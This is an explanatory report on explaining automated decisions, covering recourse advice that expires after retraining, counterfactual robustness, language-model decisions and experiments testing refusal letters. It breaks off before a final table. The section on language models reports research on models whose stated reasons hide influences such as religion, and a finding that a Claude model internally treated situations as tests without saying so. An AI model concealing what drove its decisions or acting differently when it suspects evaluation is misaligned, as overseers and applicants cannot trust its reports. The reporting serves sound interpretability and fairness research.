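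*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) analyses how advice to rejected applicants can stop working once enough of them follow it. In the paper's example, an employer's model favours programmers who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A degree teaches people to program, while GitHub activity is mostly a sign that they already can. Rejected applicants can fake the activity with a tool that posts updates every day. If enough of them do, GitHub activity will no longer count in their favour once the model is retrained.

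Ordinary recourse looks for the cheapest change that makes the model say yes. König and colleagues recommend looking for the cheapest action a that makes the person likely enough to succeed:

P(person repays | x, do(a)) ≥ t

Here t is the chance of success that the lender wants the advice to achieve. The term do(a) means that this person takes the action, which is different from observing people who had already taken it. Setting up a direct debit fails this test.

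The researchers tested both kinds of advice on college admissions data. After they retrained the model on a mixture of original applicants and people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 per cent for those who had followed ordinary advice, but did not fall for those whose advice targeted causes. The researchers had deliberately made signs of success easier to change than causes, so the experiment shows that ordinary advice can fail badly but doesn't measure how often this happens.

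Applicants can make a real improvement and still be rejected. König and colleagues construct a case in which rejected applicants earn a degree but are less able to work independently than earlier graduates. Once these applicants make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects every graduate. Advice that targets causes also requires knowing the causes, and lenders rarely know them fully. The invented lender can reasonably assume that lower debts make a loan easier to repay. A missed payment is mainly a sign of past trouble, so waiting for it to disappear from the record may improve the borrower's score more than their chance of repaying. An applicant who gets a loan this way and then defaults has not benefited from the advice.

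### Advice that expires

People may need years to raise their income or pay off debts, and lenders often retrain their models sooner. Suppose the applicant reaches €48,000, which would give a score of 602 under the old model. The new model deducts 45 points for a missed payment instead of 40, so the applicant scores 597 and is refused again after doing what the letter said.

Researchers usually measure this problem by the share of counterfactuals that still work after the model changes. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) calls this validity after retraining. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared eight methods on four datasets. They altered each original model in 200 ways, for example by retraining it on a different sample or from different random starting numbers. The table gives some of their results for HELOC, a dataset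 about home-equity credit.

| Method | Advice that still worked | Size of change required |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Copy the nearest case that the model approves | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE, which checks advice on many retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, which moves advice to where approvals are stable (strict version) | 100% | 1.367 |
| APΔS, which checks advice against small changes inside the model | 94.7% | 0.363 |

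Nearly half of the original method's advice failed, although even the most disruptive kind of model change altered only about 5 per cent of predictions on average across the four datasets. The method finds the nearest approval, which by design only just passes, so a tiny shift in the model can undo it. BetaRCE and RobX add a safety margin, but they require people to change two to three times as much. APΔS seems to give durable advice for relatively small changes on this dataset, but on breast cancer data only 58.5 per cent of its advice survived. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not consider whether people could make the changes or how long they would take, so real applicants may do worse.

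ElliCE builds in the margin by considering every model that fits the lender's data almost as well as the one in use. With θ standing for the numbers inside such a model, and R for an approximation of the set of all these models, it finds the smallest change for which

the lowest score that any θ in R gives x′ ≥ the pass mark

In one test on credit data, Turbal and colleagues compared their method, ElliCE, with a rival method, T:Rex. They counted advice as successful only if it worked on every one of a set of deliberately altered models that were nearly as accurate as the original. All of ElliCE's advice passed and none of T:Rex's did, but the changes ElliCE recommended were nearly twice as large. Turbal and colleagues also prove that, for simple linear models, covering a larger set of models always requires a larger change.

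A margin may not be enough if the lender updates its model continually. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) simulated three streams of gradually changing data. Advice from RobX, which had done well on HELOC, fell to between 29 and 35 per cent validity on one stream and between 71 and 75 per cent on another, but hardly changed on the third. Because the data were artificial, these figures don't predict a real lender's failure rate. Kostrzewa and colleagues propose revising each person's advice as the model changes, which kept at least 95 per cent of it valid. This would warn people early, but someone halfway through paying off a debt might learn that they now need to pay off more.

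Places can also be limited. If an employer interviews only the ten best applicants and tells everyone else to match the tenth, most of those who do will still not get an interview. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) studies how to give advice that stays valid for a set period under this kind of competition.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, in which the lender promises by contract to approve the person if they meet the stated conditions within a set time. This is fairer than a safety margin because the lender, not the applicant, controls when the model changes. The invented lender's applicant would need an income of about €52,000 to have a 20-point margin, but only €48,000 with a promise. A binding promise also gives the lender a good reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay. The lender would need to limit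 the promise to a year or two and exclude people whose finances had got worse in other ways.

### Advice that costs some people more

The same advice can take one person much longer to follow than another. Suppose two applicants each need to earn €18,000 more. One applicant's pay rises by €6,000 a year, so the increase takes three years. The other's rises by €2,000 a year, so it takes nine, and the model will probably have changed several times by then. The distance formula treats the two as equal because it measures euros against the spread among all applicants. If slow pay growth is more common in a minority group, members of that group will wait longer on average even if the lender refuses every group at the same rate. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) argues that recourse methods that ignore time can add to such inequalities.

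The lender can look for this pattern by estimating how long each refused applicant would take to follow its advice, and comparing the averages for different groups. If one group faces much longer waits, the lender could offer a quicker route, such as a smaller loan, or reconsider the features that cause the gap. It shouldn't just give that group easier-sounding advice, because applicants who followed it would still be refused when they came back.

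### A letter with more than one route

The invented lender could add this to its statement of reasons:

> You would have qualified with an income of about €48,000 and the same debts. You would also have qualified with debts of €3,000 instead of €12,000 and no missed payment on your record. Please check that the missed payment is yours. If it is not, we will correct your record, but you would still need a higher income or lower debts to qualify. If you meet either set of conditions by 31 December 2027 and your finances have not otherwise got worse, we will approve the same loan, even if our scoring system has changed.

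## Explaining a decision made with a language model

A language model is software that learns from huge amounts of text how to generate more of it. It can take a whole loan application as submitted, whereas the hypothetical lender's formula takes only three numbers. An employer can give it a job description and 400 CVs and ask whom to interview. A benefits office can use it to condense a 60-page file to one page for a caseworker, and an insurer can use it to draft a refusal. A deployer can also set it up as an agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, such as looking up a record, running a credit check and sending the reply.

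If a language model's summary of a case leaves out a hospital letter, a caseworker who reads only the summary won't know, so even a careful decision can go wrong because of the software. A refusal drafted by the model may give a tidy reason that the officer never considered. If an agent was used, a web page it opened during the task may have caused the decision. Nobody can find that out later unless the deployer logged every document the agent retrieved and every tool it used.

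### Why documents are harder than tables

Shapley values and LIME start from a list of features. In a CV the obvious features are the words, but assigning a share of the decision to each of 900 words would not be a useful explanation. Deleting words one at a time also produces text that no applicant would write, and there is no average CV to use as a baseline.

Counterfactual explanations require measuring how different two inputs are, and it isn't clear how to do that for documents. Changing "assisted" to "led" alters one word but may matter more than adding a paragraph about a summer job. Asking the model for the smallest change that would alter its decision doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models suggested edits that were either larger than necessary or too small to change the decision.

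Documents also contain features that nobody thought to list. When Arcuschin and colleagues varied the tone of loan applications, two of the seven models they tested approved formally worded applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A lender using a points table could not make this mistake, because the table has no row for tone.

### The reason the model gives when asked

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model why it rejected someone. The answer is usually fluent, but it is newly generated text and is not guaranteed to report what produced the decision.

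The best evidence in favour of these reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and situations, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and a reason. One task was to predict whether an employee would soon leave. Five other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar case that differed in one or two facts, once with the stated reason and once without it. If the reason is faithful, it should help. The researchers measured

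gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right in 80 cases out of 100 without the reason and 86 with it, the reason corrects 6 of the 20 mistakes, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent depending on the model. A model's own reasons helped more than reasons written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. A deployer should therefore not have a second model write the reasons for the first one's decisions.

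However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the stated reasons misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited the principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who read only the first answer would have thought it was applying the principle regardless of sex. Such cases were not typical, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading reasons were more common if education or occupation changed, but not if sex, race or age did.

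The reason given for a refusal is often that the application lacks something, and this kind of reason can be tested directly. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons with small open models that chose between short profiles to answer quiz questions. When a model rejected a profile for lacking, say, a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence with one and asked again. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

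In the main test of three models, with about 380 cases, only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected profile in 25 cases, and only the irrelevant sentence did so in 7. The stated reasons therefore seem to have had some connection with the choices. But three other models showed no clear effect, and the main result weakened when Rastogi compared only sentences that fitted the text about equally well.

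In a pilot for the same study, about 32 per cent of the model's specific complaints were false, because the profile contained what was supposedly missing. Quiz answers are very different from job applications, so the rate may be quite different for an employer. But a clerk can check in a minute whether a CV really lacks the certificate named in the refusal letter, and no employer should send the letter before someone has checked.

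### The reasoning text before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the decision, so it seems to be better evidence of how the decision was made than a reason requested afterwards. However, it can leave out something that influenced the answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues corrupted the text to test whether the answer would change.

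In much of the later research, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and examine cases where the model switches to B. The reasoning counts as faithful if it mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found faithfulness rates as low as 25 per cent for some kinds of hint. It also reports a keyword count in which 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. If the same happens with job applications, a letter based on the final answer will leave out influences that are visible in the reasoning, so the deployer should keep both the reasoning and the final answer.

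*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but it is less reassuring for an applicant, because accurate reasoning can still omit the one fact they would want to challenge.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such omissions in realistic decisions. Seven models from 2025 screened 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. For each fact that might matter, the researchers made one version that emphasised it and another that removed or downplayed it. They called the fact a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

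In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The reasoning for the refusal described the applicant's debts as too serious to overlook, while the reasoning for the approval described the same debts as outweighed by other strengths. A refused applicant who received this reasoning would have started paying off debts. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

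The hidden influences in hiring shifted decisions by about 3 to 5 points. In all three tasks, hidden influences involving sex favoured women and those involving race favoured minorities, although the researchers warn that other differences between the applications may have affected the direction. On loans, a model trained to reason at length had as many hidden influences as an ordinary model from the same family.

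These results may make the newest models' decisions look easier to explain than they are. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, the reasoning it does write explains less of its decision.

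### Changing one fact and running the file again

Changing a fact in the input shows whether it affects the decision, without relying on anything the model writes about itself. Suppose an employer's language model refuses an applicant an interview and gives lack of experience managing staff as the reason. The applicant suspects that the real reason is a line in the CV about being branch secretary of a trade union.

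The employer runs the CV through the model 100 times unchanged and 100 times with "trade union" changed to "gardening society". The model, instructions and job description must be the same as in the real decision. Even adding a request for reasons could spoil the test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites research in which models answered less accurately when asked for an explanation. As a control, the employer also runs the CV 100 times with only the applicant's hobby changed, from the cello to the piano.

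| Version of the CV | Interviews in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As it stands | 30 |
| "Trade union" changed to "gardening society" | 48 |
| "Cello" changed to "piano" | 33 |

Changing the union line raised the interview rate by 18 points. With p₁ and p₂ standing for the two rates, 0.30 and 0.48, the usual 95 per cent range for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100]

which runs from about 5 to 31 points. Zero is outside the range, so the line probably does lower this applicant's chances. Compared with the control, the difference is 15 points, with a range of about 2 to 28. The control matters because any edit can disturb a model. Rastogi's strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was in the profile the model had named as rejected than when it was in one the model had never mentioned.

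The test does not prove that the union line caused this particular refusal, since the altered CV was also refused in 52 of 100 runs. The unaltered CV got an interview in 30 runs, so the refusal was partly due to chance. An honest employer would tell the applicant this, and an employer that is uncomfortable disclosing it should not base the decision on a single run.

Some deployers adjust the settings so that the same input always gives the same output. Repeating the run a hundred times then gives no more information than running it once, and the employer would need to vary details that should not matter, such as the layout, to learn how close the decision was.

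If changing the line had made no visible difference, it could still have influenced the model, because a hundred runs are too few to detect shifts of the size that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring. The employer would need about 2,100 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 34 per cent, and the result would apply only to this CV. A regulator who wants to know whether the model marks down trade unionists in general should alter many CVs, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

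Testing many facts raises the risk of a false alarm. If an employer tests twenty changes that don't affect the decision, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 in 100 for each, on average one will look significant by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the accepted rate by the number of facts tested, which lowers it to 1 in 400 for twenty facts. The 18-point difference would arise by chance about 3 times in 400, so it would no longer count as significant. The employer should test a few facts chosen in advance, starting with the stated reason and whatever the applicant suspects.

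Changing only one fact is also hard. Mentioning a "gardening society", for example, might suggest an older applicant. An automated check by Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 per cent of the facts they had planned to test, because the edits risked changing something else. The answers also need checking. Rastogi's software at first misread 17.1 per cent of the responses it could be checked against, recording the option the model had just rejected as the one it chose.

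### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and researchers have begun to translate these into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numbers in text and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewarded the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately but did not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description can read well and still be wrong.

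When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity before releasing it, the researchers found signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. They supported these findings with other methods. In principle, a similar examination could show that a model had represented a loan applicant's religion even though its written reasoning never mentioned it. But the model processes every line of an application, so the fact that it represented the applicant's religion doesn't show that religion affected the decision. To test that, the lender would still have to change the stated religion and run the application again.

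Readings of a model's internal activity may also help explain why its stated reasons are incomplete. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can report only a limited part of its internal activity, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If something in that automatic processing tips a decision, asking the model for its reasons may not reveal it.

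In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the Anthropic team had shifted from trying to explain models completely, which had proved difficult, to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was more promising, and Anthropic already used such tools to monitor its models, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier.

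If the developers don't yet rely mainly on these readings, a lender should not put one in a refusal letter. Most deployers could not produce one anyway, because they rent a model over the internet and receive only its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for some open models, which a deployer can run itself. For now, the readings are best used to suggest which facts to test.

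### Letting the model extract facts and a rule decide

A deployer can avoid much of this difficulty by not letting the language model decide. The model only fills in a form from the documents, and a published rule turns the form into a decision. The employer might give 2 points for each year of managing staff, up to 10, and 5 for a food safety certificate, and interview everyone with at least 12. It could then write:

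> You scored 9 points and needed 12. We counted two years of managing staff (page 2 of your CV, 4 points) and a food safety certificate (page 3, 5 points). Please tell us if we have missed anything.

If page 3 also shows two more years as a shift manager, the applicant can point to them. The corrected score is then 13, and the applicant gets an interview. The explanation is faithful because the rule produced the result, and the applicant can check every fact in it. The form has no field for the trade union, so the union can affect the result only by changing what the model extracts. The employer can test for that by running the extraction on both versions of the CV.

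One drawback of this design is that extraction can go wrong. Rastogi's models often missed facts in profiles only a few lines long. The employer can run the extraction several times and have a person resolve any differences between the results, but this check won't catch a mistake the model makes every time. The applicant therefore needs to see the completed form, preferably before the decision.

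The form can also reintroduce judgement. "Years of managing staff" is fairly easy to verify, but a box for "leadership potential, 1 to 10" would let the model make the decision again. The employer has to restrict the form to facts that two careful readers would usually agree on. This excludes whatever doesn't fit the form, such as an unusual career that a good recruiter would have noticed. A published rule also encourages people to write their CVs to suit it, and someone has to defend choosing 12 points over 10.

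The loss of accuracy will vary with the task, and a deployer can measure it by running both designs on past cases. For benefits, where the law already lists the conditions for entitlement, the loss should be small and the case for a rule is strong. For a job that depends on the quality of someone's writing, a form will miss much of what matters, so it would be better for a person to read the shortlisted applications and give their own reasons.

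### What regulators have said about stated reasons

Existing rules cover reasons written by a language model, though most don't mention them specifically. The EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and American lenders must give the factors they actually considered or scored. Neither standard makes an exception for a model that can describe its own decision fluently. A lender that copies the model's stated reason into a letter without checking it takes a legal risk, because the reason may be false.

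In a 2022 circular, the American consumer finance regulator expected lenders to be able to check post-hoc explanations. A reason that a language model gives after its decision fits that description well. The regulator has since withdrawn the circular, but checking is still the only way for a lender to know whether its reasons meet the legal standard.

Min reports in *The ADM moment* that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement work in 2027. Min argues that privacy law suits AI agents better than AI acts do, because it applies each time an organisation processes personal data, while AI acts mainly control which systems reach the market. This description of AI acts fits most of the EU's AI Act, but not Article 86, which concerns individual decisions. An employer that uses an agent to screen applicants should expect a regulator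 to ask what the agent read, what it did with the information, and how the employer knows that the reasons in its letters to applicants are true.

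## Testing whether an explanation helps the person who gets it

A lender can follow every legal rule and still send a letter explaining a decision that doesn't help the person who reads it. Lenders can find out whether a letter helps by testing it on people. Researchers have measured at least four effects of explanations: understanding (whether readers can say how the decision was made), error detection (whether they challenge a wrong decision and leave a correct one alone), trust (how readily they go along with a system), and sense of fairness (whether they think the decision was just).

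An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. The applicant to the hypothetical lender might understand that a missed payment lowered their score by 40 points, find the letter thorough and fair, and never ask whether the missed payment was really theirs.

### The FCA's experiment with 8,860 people

The most useful test for lenders comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 adults the same five credit card decisions. Participants imagined being the applicant and read a profile they were to treat as true, then the lender's letter. They could accept or challenge each decision, and they earned money for each correct answer. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes.

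One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three refusals were wrong. In one, the lender's data showed a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile. In the other two, the algorithm turned down someone earning £180,000 because of a single debt collection account, and someone earning £280,000 without considering their income. The researchers counted these two refusals as wrong because they predicted that both applicants would keep up their payments.

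Each participant received one of four kinds of letter, chosen at random:

- The data list showed all six facts on file, where each came from and the average for past applicants. It did not say which facts had counted.
- The reasons letter showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt.
- The combined letter added the averages and sources to the reasons letter.
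- The rule letter added the exact rule to the combined letter, such as "if debt collection accounts are greater than 0.5, reject".

The table gives the result for the data list and the difference, in percentage points, for each of the other letters.

| Share of participants who | Data list | Reasons | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
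| Challenged the refusal based on one debt collection account | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored a high income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Knew which change would help the applicant most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Said they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

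Across all five decisions, people who got the data list judged correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the reasons letter, 78 per cent for the combined letter and 75 per cent for the rule letter. People in every group accepted the correct decisions about equally often, so the data list did not simply make people more likely to complain.

The ranking depends on which errors the researchers planted, and two of the three were in the algorithm's rule. If all three had been wrong records, with the same effect each time, the reasons letter would have been 1 or 2 points ahead of the data list. So a lender whose usual problem is bad credit bureau data should not conclude that the data list is best.

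The data list also did worse on wrong records than the 2-point gap suggests. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, among people who challenged a refusal when the record was wrong, 69 per cent of those with the data list could pick the right reason from a set of options, compared with 80 per cent of those with the reasons letter. Of everyone given the data list, just under two-thirds both challenged the refusal and identified the right reason, compared with about three-quarters of those given the reasons letter. This matters because, according to the letters, the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason.

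### Why more explanation hid some errors

One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses is that a simple error is easier to spot when there is less to read. In the wrong-record case, the reasons letter had a single row, showing one debt collection account, while the data list had six rows. Anyone who compared the letter with the profile could see the mismatch. If the algorithm had used twenty facts, the reasons letter would have been long too, and its advantage might have disappeared.

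The other hypothesis is that people who see how an algorithm works check whether it followed its rule and stop asking whether the rule is good. The best evidence is the rule letter, which differed from the combined letter only by the added rule. Adding the rule cut challenges from 71 to 59 per cent when the algorithm had relied on a single debt collection account, and from 36 to 31 per cent when it had ignored a high income.

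Another possible cause is that only the data list drew attention to how unusual the applicant's income was. Everyone could see the £180,000 income in the profile, but the data list put it beside an average of £43,166, while the other letters left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it. The experiment could not separate these causes, and the researchers say they did not design it to.

An earlier set of experiments also found that showing people how a model works can make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. People who saw a formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better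 at following it when it was right. When a flat had more bathrooms than bedrooms and the model priced it far too high, people who could see the formula corrected the price less.

Two changes to the task helped. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual flats, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. A lender could do both by pointing out anything unusual in the file and asking applicants for their own figures before showing them the lender's.

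The FCA's results give deployers a reason not to print their whole formula in a letter. But a lender can't send only the data list, because it leaves out the reasons that American and EU law require. The formula may also be useful to an adviser who can tell whether it is sensible.

One promising design is a letter that briefly lists the facts that affected the decision, then separately lists the facts the lender held but did not use and asks, "Should any of these have made a difference?" Nobody in the experiment saw a letter like this, so a lender would have to test it.

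### How far the results apply to real refusals

A real applicant has more at stake than a participant earning a small bonus, and may read more carefully or be too upset to read at all. Participants only had to click "challenge", without the letters, documents and time that a real challenge takes. They also had a true profile in front of them, while a real applicant has to remember whether they missed a payment two years ago. The experiment therefore measured whether people noticed errors under favourable conditions, not whether they would get a refusal reversed.

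Wrong decisions were unusually common, since three of the four refusals were mistakes. Someone who challenged every refusal and accepted the approval would have scored 80 per cent, close to the average for the data list. Most people did not do this, and accepted the correct refusal. But that refusal was easy to recognise as correct, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96 per cent of their credit limit. The results don't show how often a letter would lead people to challenge a correct but borderline refusal.

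Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the letters was better than no explanation. Belton and colleagues used a simplified algorithm and a single product, and caution that results may differ for other decisions. The safest conclusion is that a lender can't use how complete a letter looks to predict whether it will work.

### Feeling informed and feeling fairly treated

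The FCA's participants knew more about the algorithm when their letters gave reasons for its decisions. They were also much better at identifying which change would help the applicant most, which a person needs to know for recourse. But the same letters made them worse at challenging a bad rule. A deployer that tests only whether people understand its letter could therefore choose one that makes bad rules harder to challenge.

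Every letter said that the tool did not make decisions on its own, but some readers of each letter still misunderstood its role. The tool compared applicants with similar people and flagged risky ones for manual review. Only 46 per cent of people who got the data list picked this description, and about 34 per cent of those who got the rule letter did. A rule that ends in "reject the application" may well lead people to think that nobody reviews the result.

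As judgement got worse, people said they would feel more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm if they thought it was wrong. Someone can be sure that they would speak up and still never notice a mistake, so this answer is weak evidence of whether a letter protects them.

People don't always like the explanation that helps them most. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared explanations of software that predicts how a business process will turn out. Participants were most satisfied with rule-based explanations, but counterfactual ones improved their performance. None of the explanations significantly changed their confidence in their decisions.

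How fair a decision seems depends on more than the explanation. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, gave participants invented cases that all ended badly, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. They asked about several kinds of justice, including whether the process was sound, whether the outcome was deserved, and whether the decision-maker had treated the person with dignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same participant saw several styles. When participants saw only one style, differences between the cases hid any effect.

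Real applicants normally get one letter, so a test that has people compare four versions side by side can exaggerate how much the wording matters to them. Their views on fairness also depend heavily on the outcome. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of five explanation styles, in which explanations generally improved understanding, but whether people got a favourable result had more influence on how fair they thought the decision was. If a lender surveys all its applicants about fairness, the results may therefore mostly reflect how many it approved.

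### When the reader is deciding about someone else

Explanations also go to loan officers, caseworkers and others who review a system's output. These explanations can help the affected person only if the reviewer looks at them, and some reviewers have a reason not to.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Online recruits, not bank staff, acted as loan officers, and *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) planned for 2,500 of them. An AI had rated one of two borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when they could.

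Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, reports that people whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The increase in avoidance was largest when they knew the explanation might reveal the use of race and gender. It almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic information, so these participants were not simply saving time.

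When explanations showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for race or gender, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. People who avoided the explanation were therefore avoiding information that might have cost them money. A bank can reduce this avoidance by showing the explanation automatically and by not tying reviewers' pay to loan repayment. Bonuses at a real bank are far larger than a dollar, but a real officer may also fear an audit, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

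A second experiment found a more innocent reason for ignoring explanations. Participants learned that a borrower's two-year gap in employment was due to full-time study. This made an explanation more valuable, because it could show whether the AI had wrongly counted the gap against the borrower. Yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent, and rose only after someone walked them through the reasoning. Reviewers may need the same training to combine what an applicant tells them with what the system reports.

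There is only weak evidence that it helps to show reviewers that a system may be biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal training decided whether to grant parole in cases adapted from real criminal records. They worked alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. Accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout, and people agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it. They rated the system's usability at 76 out of 100 when they worked alone and 65 with the chart.

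The main reported result is a fall in bias, measured as the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. The gap was 27 points when participants decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. A completely unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, which is close to the reported fall. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this similarity is a strong reason to repeat the study with equal numbers. The share of parole refusals that were right also rose, from 45 to 63 per cent, though this measure is also unstable over eight decisions.

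Encouraging reviewers to question the system may help more than giving them another chart. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. Explanations can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its recommendation than when it doesn't.

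### A test that a deployer can run

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires British financial firms to test and monitor what they send to consumers where appropriate. Other deployers can test a new letter in the same way before sending it.

1. **Choose one main outcome.** If the letter is for contestation, measure whether people challenge wrong decisions, accept correct ones and name the error. If it is for recourse, measure whether they can pick a change that would lead to approval. Record satisfaction as well, but don't let it decide the winner.
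2. **Plant errors that matter.** The invented lender could use someone with an income of €40,000, a debt ratio of 25 and one missed payment, who scores 570. If the payment belongs to a stranger, the correct score is 610 and the refusal is wrong. Add a case in which the rule leaves out something important, and have experienced staff agree beforehand that the refusal is wrong. Include correct refusals too, some of them close to the line.
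3. **Write versions that differ in one respect.** Compare the present letter with one that adds the rule, for example, or one that lists the unused facts. Include a version with no reasons, where the law allows it in a test, to learn whether the explanation helps at all.
4. **Try them on a few people first.** Ask each person to explain the letter back in their own words. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed credit explanations to a small group of legal experts, who found them hard to understand and short of information. Ordinary applicants are unlikely to find such explanations easier.
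5. **Give each person one version at random.** Recruit people like those who will receive the letter, including weak readers and people reading on a phone. Pay for correct answers, and count people who give up as not having found the error, as the FCA did.

The deployer also has to decide how many people to test. Let p₁ be the share who find the error with the present letter, and p₂ the share that would make the new letter worth adopting. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the number needed in each group is

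n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Comparing three new letters with the present one requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 510 per group. To detect a difference of only 5 points, the FCA planned for 2,215 people per group. A small charity that can't recruit hundreds of people can still test for large improvements, since detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent takes fewer than 40 people per group.

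### Signs that an explanation only reassures

An explanation only reassures if people feel better about decisions but become no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The simplest measure is

net detection = share who challenge wrong refusals − share who challenge correct refusals

Suppose the invented lender tests three new letters and gets these results:

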